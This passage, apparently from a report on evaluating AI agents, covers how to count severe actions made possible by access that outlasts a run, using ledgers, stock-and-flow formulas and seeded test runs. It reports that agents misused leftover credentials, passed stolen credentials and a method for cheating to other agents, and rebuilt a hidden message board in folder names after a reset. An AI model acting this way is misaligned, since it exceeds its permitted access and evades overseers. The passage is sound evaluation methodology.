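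Clustering by parent run avoids this mistake. The evaluator can bootstrap as before, keeping all continuations of a parent run together, even those from different saved states, such as steps 14 and 19. Repeated runs of one task still belong in a single cluster.

The best number of continuations per state depends on how many steps it takes to obtain a new state. A standard result for two-stage samples gives √[(steps per new state / steps per continuation) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]. If a full run takes 50 steps and a continuation takes 25, a new state from A takes 20 times as many steps as a continuation, and the best number is about 7. For B, whose states take 100 times as many steps as a continuation, it is about 15.

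Repeated continuations are more useful for comparing models, because both models can start from the same states. With ten continuations per model from each of A's 100 states, the 5-point difference between A and B has a margin of about ±2.8 points, if the difference is similar in every state. If each model had continued from its own separate sample of 100 such states, the margin would have been about ±6.4 points, too wide to tell the models apart. B's 1,000 runs produce only 20 states, so ten continuations per model from each of them give a margin of ±7.9 points. The tester could therefore be fairly confident that B behaves better than A in the situations A creates, but would need more runs of B to conclude the same about the rarer and more dangerous situations B creates.

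## Access that outlasts a run or passes to other agents

When the backup agent's run ended, its token still worked, its account still had the write role and the alert was still off. If another agent starts work under the same account the next morning, it can delete customer data from its first step without having done anything to get that access. The opportunity that the backup agent created is therefore a given opportunity for the second agent.

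The reach test also applies when an agent posts a credential where others can read it, as agents did on the shared message board in July. Suppose the step limit is two. If an agent that starts later can read the post in one operation and take a severe action in the next, it has a given opportunity. An agent that was already running when the post appeared also has a given opportunity, because it did nothing to create it. But if an agent first has to find the board, it needs three operations, so the severe action is out of reach at the start and finding the board is a separate creation event.

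*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that privilege creep can continue after a run because a token may still be valid when its task is complete. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, researchers usually treat credentials as fixed configuration, and almost nobody has studied how to retire a token once it is no longer needed. OpenAI reports that on July 9, agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack obtained access tokens valid for a year. OpenAI shut the evaluation down 11 days later.

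### One ledger for the creator and one for the user

When one agent creates access and another misuses it, an evaluator needs two separate counts of severe actions. One count attributes each action to the agent whose earlier step made it possible, and the other attributes it to the agent that took it.

In an invented example, a company has a repair agent and a clean-up agent, and each runs 1,000 times a month. The repair agent creates an opportunity in 50 runs and never uses one. The clean-up agent never creates an opportunity, but in 200 runs it starts with access that the repair agent left behind, and in 10 of those runs it deletes a customer database.

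| | Repair agent | Clean-up agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities created | 50 | 0 |
| Runs that start with leftover access | 0 | 200 |
| Severe actions in the creator's ledger | 10 | 0 |
| Severe actions in the user's ledger | 0 | 10 |

If the company keeps only the user's ledger, the repair agent has a perfect record. The company might replace the clean-up agent with one that uses 2% of the access it finds instead of 5%. The company would still have about four deletions a month, and the repair agent would keep leaving access behind.

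If the company keeps only the creator's ledger, the clean-up agent has a perfect record. The company might then trust it with administrator rights in every run. At a use rate of 5%, that would lead to about 50 deletions a month.

Testing each agent separately in a clean environment would miss the problem. The repair agent would create access but not use it, the clean-up agent would have no access to misuse, and both would have a severe-action rate of zero.

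The two ledgers describe the same 10 deletions, so adding them together would count each deletion twice. Some severe actions also have more than one creator. If the repair agent's token was due to expire on Monday and another agent renewed it, a deletion made with it on Tuesday depended on both agents. The creator's ledger should name both agents but count one deletion.

The evaluator has to give each opportunity in these ledgers an identifier that stays the same across runs, or nobody can connect the clean-up agent's deletion with the repair agent's token. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) warns that credentials captured in one session can surface in another even when each session complies with its policy on its own. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change their own memory and tools, asks which stored change altered later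 behaviour and whether anyone can still contain or repair its influence. The creator's ledger has to include both answers, because tracing a token to its source doesn't revoke it.

### How many opportunities are live at once

The number of usable leftovers depends on how quickly agents create them and how long they last:

**live opportunities = opportunities created per day × average lifetime in days**

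By Little's law, the average number of opportunities live at once equals the rate at which agents create them multiplied by the average time each lasts. If a company's agents create 0.5 opportunities a day and each lasts 30 days, an average of 15 are live at once. If each lasts one day, the average is 0.5, so the company can cut the number by a factor of 30 without changing how its agents behave.

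These are long-run averages, and a short evaluation that starts with no live opportunities never reaches them. With a 30-day lifetime, nothing expires in the first three days, so the number of live opportunities rises from zero to 1.5 over that period and averages 0.75.

Suppose that each later run has a 1% chance of starting with any given live opportunity (all figures here are invented). In the long deployment, with 15 opportunities live, about 14% of runs start with at least one, compared with about 0.75% in the three-day evaluation. If agents use an opportunity to take a severe action in 2% of those runs, this happens in 0.28% of all runs in the deployment and 0.015% in the evaluation. At 50 runs a day, the deployment would have about one such action a week, while the evaluation would have about a 2% chance of recording any.

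The calculation uses the average lifetime, which can be much longer than the typical one. A security firm's analysis of files from the Hugging Face attack, published by SC World, describes one stolen session credential that was valid for about six hours and a database credential with no expiry date. Suppose that nine in ten of a company's leftovers last six hours and the other one lasts a year. The average lifetime is then almost 37 days, and at 0.5 new opportunities a day, about 18 are live at any time. Nearly all of those last a year, so shortening the six-hour credentials would barely reduce the total.

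A three-day test can't measure a 30-day access lifetime, because the test ends before most of the access it observes has expired. The evaluator should read each credential's expiry date if it has one, and otherwise leave the environment in place and check later whether the access still works.

The formula also assumes that leftovers don't produce more leftovers. They did in July, when agents used one stolen credential to get the next. If each live opportunity leads to r new ones a day, the long-run number becomes:

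**live opportunities = created per day × lifetime / (1 − r × lifetime)**

Suppose each live opportunity leads to r new ones a day. With a 30-day lifetime, raising r from 0 to 0.02 increases the number of live opportunities from 15 to 37.5. With a one-day lifetime, the number rises only from 0.5 to 0.51. If r times the lifetime in days is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until someone intervenes. For a 30-day lifetime, this happens when each opportunity leads to at least one more in those 30 days.

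### Memory files and notes to successors

Some agents keep access from one run to the next through what they write down. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores an agent's instructions and long-term memory in text files. OpenClaw adds the instruction files to the agent's context on every turn, and prompts the agent to save important information before shortening the agent's history. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

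A credential can get into such a file without any bad intent. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a project's configuration file and save the key findings to memory. The findings it saves include the file's passwords. If the framework loads that note at the start of the next run, the agent has the passwords at step 0, and the evaluator should record them as a given opportunity with an earlier run as the creator.

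Agents can also pass on a method through notes. About ten hours after the July message board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, who gave it a dossier of unfinished research on how to cheat. The newcomer later directed much of the work. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that came from it, directly or through others. A method counts as part of an opportunity if it brings a severe action closer. A working recipe for exploiting an unknown flaw does this, because an agent of ordinary skill can follow it.

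An instruction such as "always delete old databases when space is short" gives the next agent no new access, so it isn't a creation event, but it may make that agent more likely to use whatever access it has. The evaluator should record the instruction under its own heading in the creator's ledger and measure its effect on the use rate.

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of harmful rules planted in agents' memories, some models stored a rule without acting on it, while four others sent data out in at least 9 of 10 runs. If both kinds of model shared a memory store, a model that looked safe could pass the rule to one that would obey it. The study did not validly test this transfer, because its only experiments with a separate writer and reader came before a fix to the memory tool. Its memory store also didn't record which model wrote each entry, so an evaluator couldn't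 have used it to fill in the creator's ledger.

### What 1,000 runs are worth when they share state

One leftover access token can lead to severe actions in 20 different runs, and revoking it would prevent all of them. Because these actions share a cause, they aren't independent evidence, just as several events in one run aren't.

The usual correction is the same one that applies to many continuations from one saved state, with groups of runs that share an environment in place of saved states:

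**effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

Here, n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each group and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*. For repeated runs of a set of tasks, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. For shared environments, it is the share that comes from differences between groups.

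| ρ | 1,000 runs in 20 separate groups of 50 | 1,000 runs in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 671 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 64 | 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 |

This loss of effective sample size can make a clean result too weak to justify passing a model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that an evaluator needs 299 harmless trials to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate, assuming the trials are approximately independent. By that standard, 1,000 clean runs in 20 groups are enough if the correlation between runs in the same group (ρ) is 0.01, but not if it is 0.1. With only one group, the evaluator can't estimate ρ because there is no other group to compare it with.

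Agents that interact may also change in ways that last beyond the conversation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and gave them a short personality questionnaire before and after. In both budget scenarios, these copies' answers shifted about 0.18 points more per personality trait than those of copies that had the same private briefings but no discussion. The researchers conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation.

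That is a sensible rule, but the experiment is only indirect evidence for it. Copies that wrote the same amount by themselves shifted about three-quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Building up a long history may therefore explain most of the change. The average shift also doesn't show how alike the members of a group became, which is what ρ measures. And the experiment measured answers to a questionnaire, not harmful actions such as deleting a database. The relay experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more relevant to harm, because both agents broke the rules in four times as many relays as multiplying their separate rates would predict.

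Runs can be related even if the agents never exchange anything. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) names runs launched together on the same infrastructure as the most plausible case, and recommends comparing runs from different batches. This works if each batch starts fresh. It would have failed for the agents launched on July 10 and 11, which joined a message board that earlier agents had set up on July 8. An evaluator should therefore group runs by what they could read or change, regardless of when they launched.

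### Resetting, sharing or seeding

An evaluator can reset everything between runs, which keeps the runs close to independent and gives a clean measurement of the creation rate. But no run then starts with access left over from earlier runs, so the evaluator learns nothing about how long access lasts or which other agents would use it, and the repair agent and the clean-up agent would both pass.

A reset may also be incomplete, because it can remove agents' notes but not what the model learned in training. OpenAI's rebuild of its package server removed the old notes, but two days after the rebuilt server came up in July, agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI notes that the model had been trained while the old board existed. It had also found that training rewarded agents for improvised communication.

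The evaluator can instead *keep the shared state and treat the whole group as one trial*. This setup is closest to a real deployment, and it can reveal chains of events that nobody thought to test. Shapira and colleagues did something similar when 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory, email and, in some cases, a shared chat server. They reported eleven case studies of failure and said they weren't trying to estimate failure rates.

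Estimating a rate this way takes many runs. Even if 20 separate groups of 50 runs contain no severe action, the upper bound is 13.9% per group, which is too high to reassure most companies. Early events also change what can happen later. Once an agent has deleted the only customer database, no other agent in the group can do so, so a low count of deletions may only mean that the first one came early. A group that runs for less time than its leftovers last will also understate how many accumulate.

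The remaining choice is to *seed runs with leftovers from earlier ones*. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes a suitable test harness. One agent completes a task, the harness saves its workspace, and a new agent starts the next task from those files in a fresh container with a new home directory. An evaluator studying leftover access would need to keep the original home directory as well, because command-line tools often store their logins there.

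In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on agents with no earlier approvals and on agents that still held approvals from harmless tasks. The leftover approvals raised the attacks' success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points. Because these agents were under attack, the result doesn't show how often an agent would misuse leftover access unprompted.

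The results also depend on which leftovers the evaluator plants. An administrator's password at the top of a memory file will produce a higher use rate than an old token in a folder that agents seldom open. It is safest to plant a random sample of what earlier runs left behind, including expired tokens and useless notes. If 14% of deployed runs start with live access but half of the seeded runs do, the evaluator has to reweight the results before forecasting the rate of severe actions in deployment.

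The evaluator can combine these methods. Runs with a full reset give the creation rate, later checks on what they left behind give the lifetimes, and seeded runs give the use rate for leftovers. The stock-and-flow calculation turns these into a forecast, which the evaluator can check with a few long trials with shared state. In the earlier example, the forecast was about four severe actions from leftovers in a 30-day period, once the number of live opportunities had levelled off. If a trial recorded 15, the evaluator should first look at the creator's ledger. Fifteen deletions with one token would point to a single unlucky leak, but different tokens would suggest that agents were using old access to create more.
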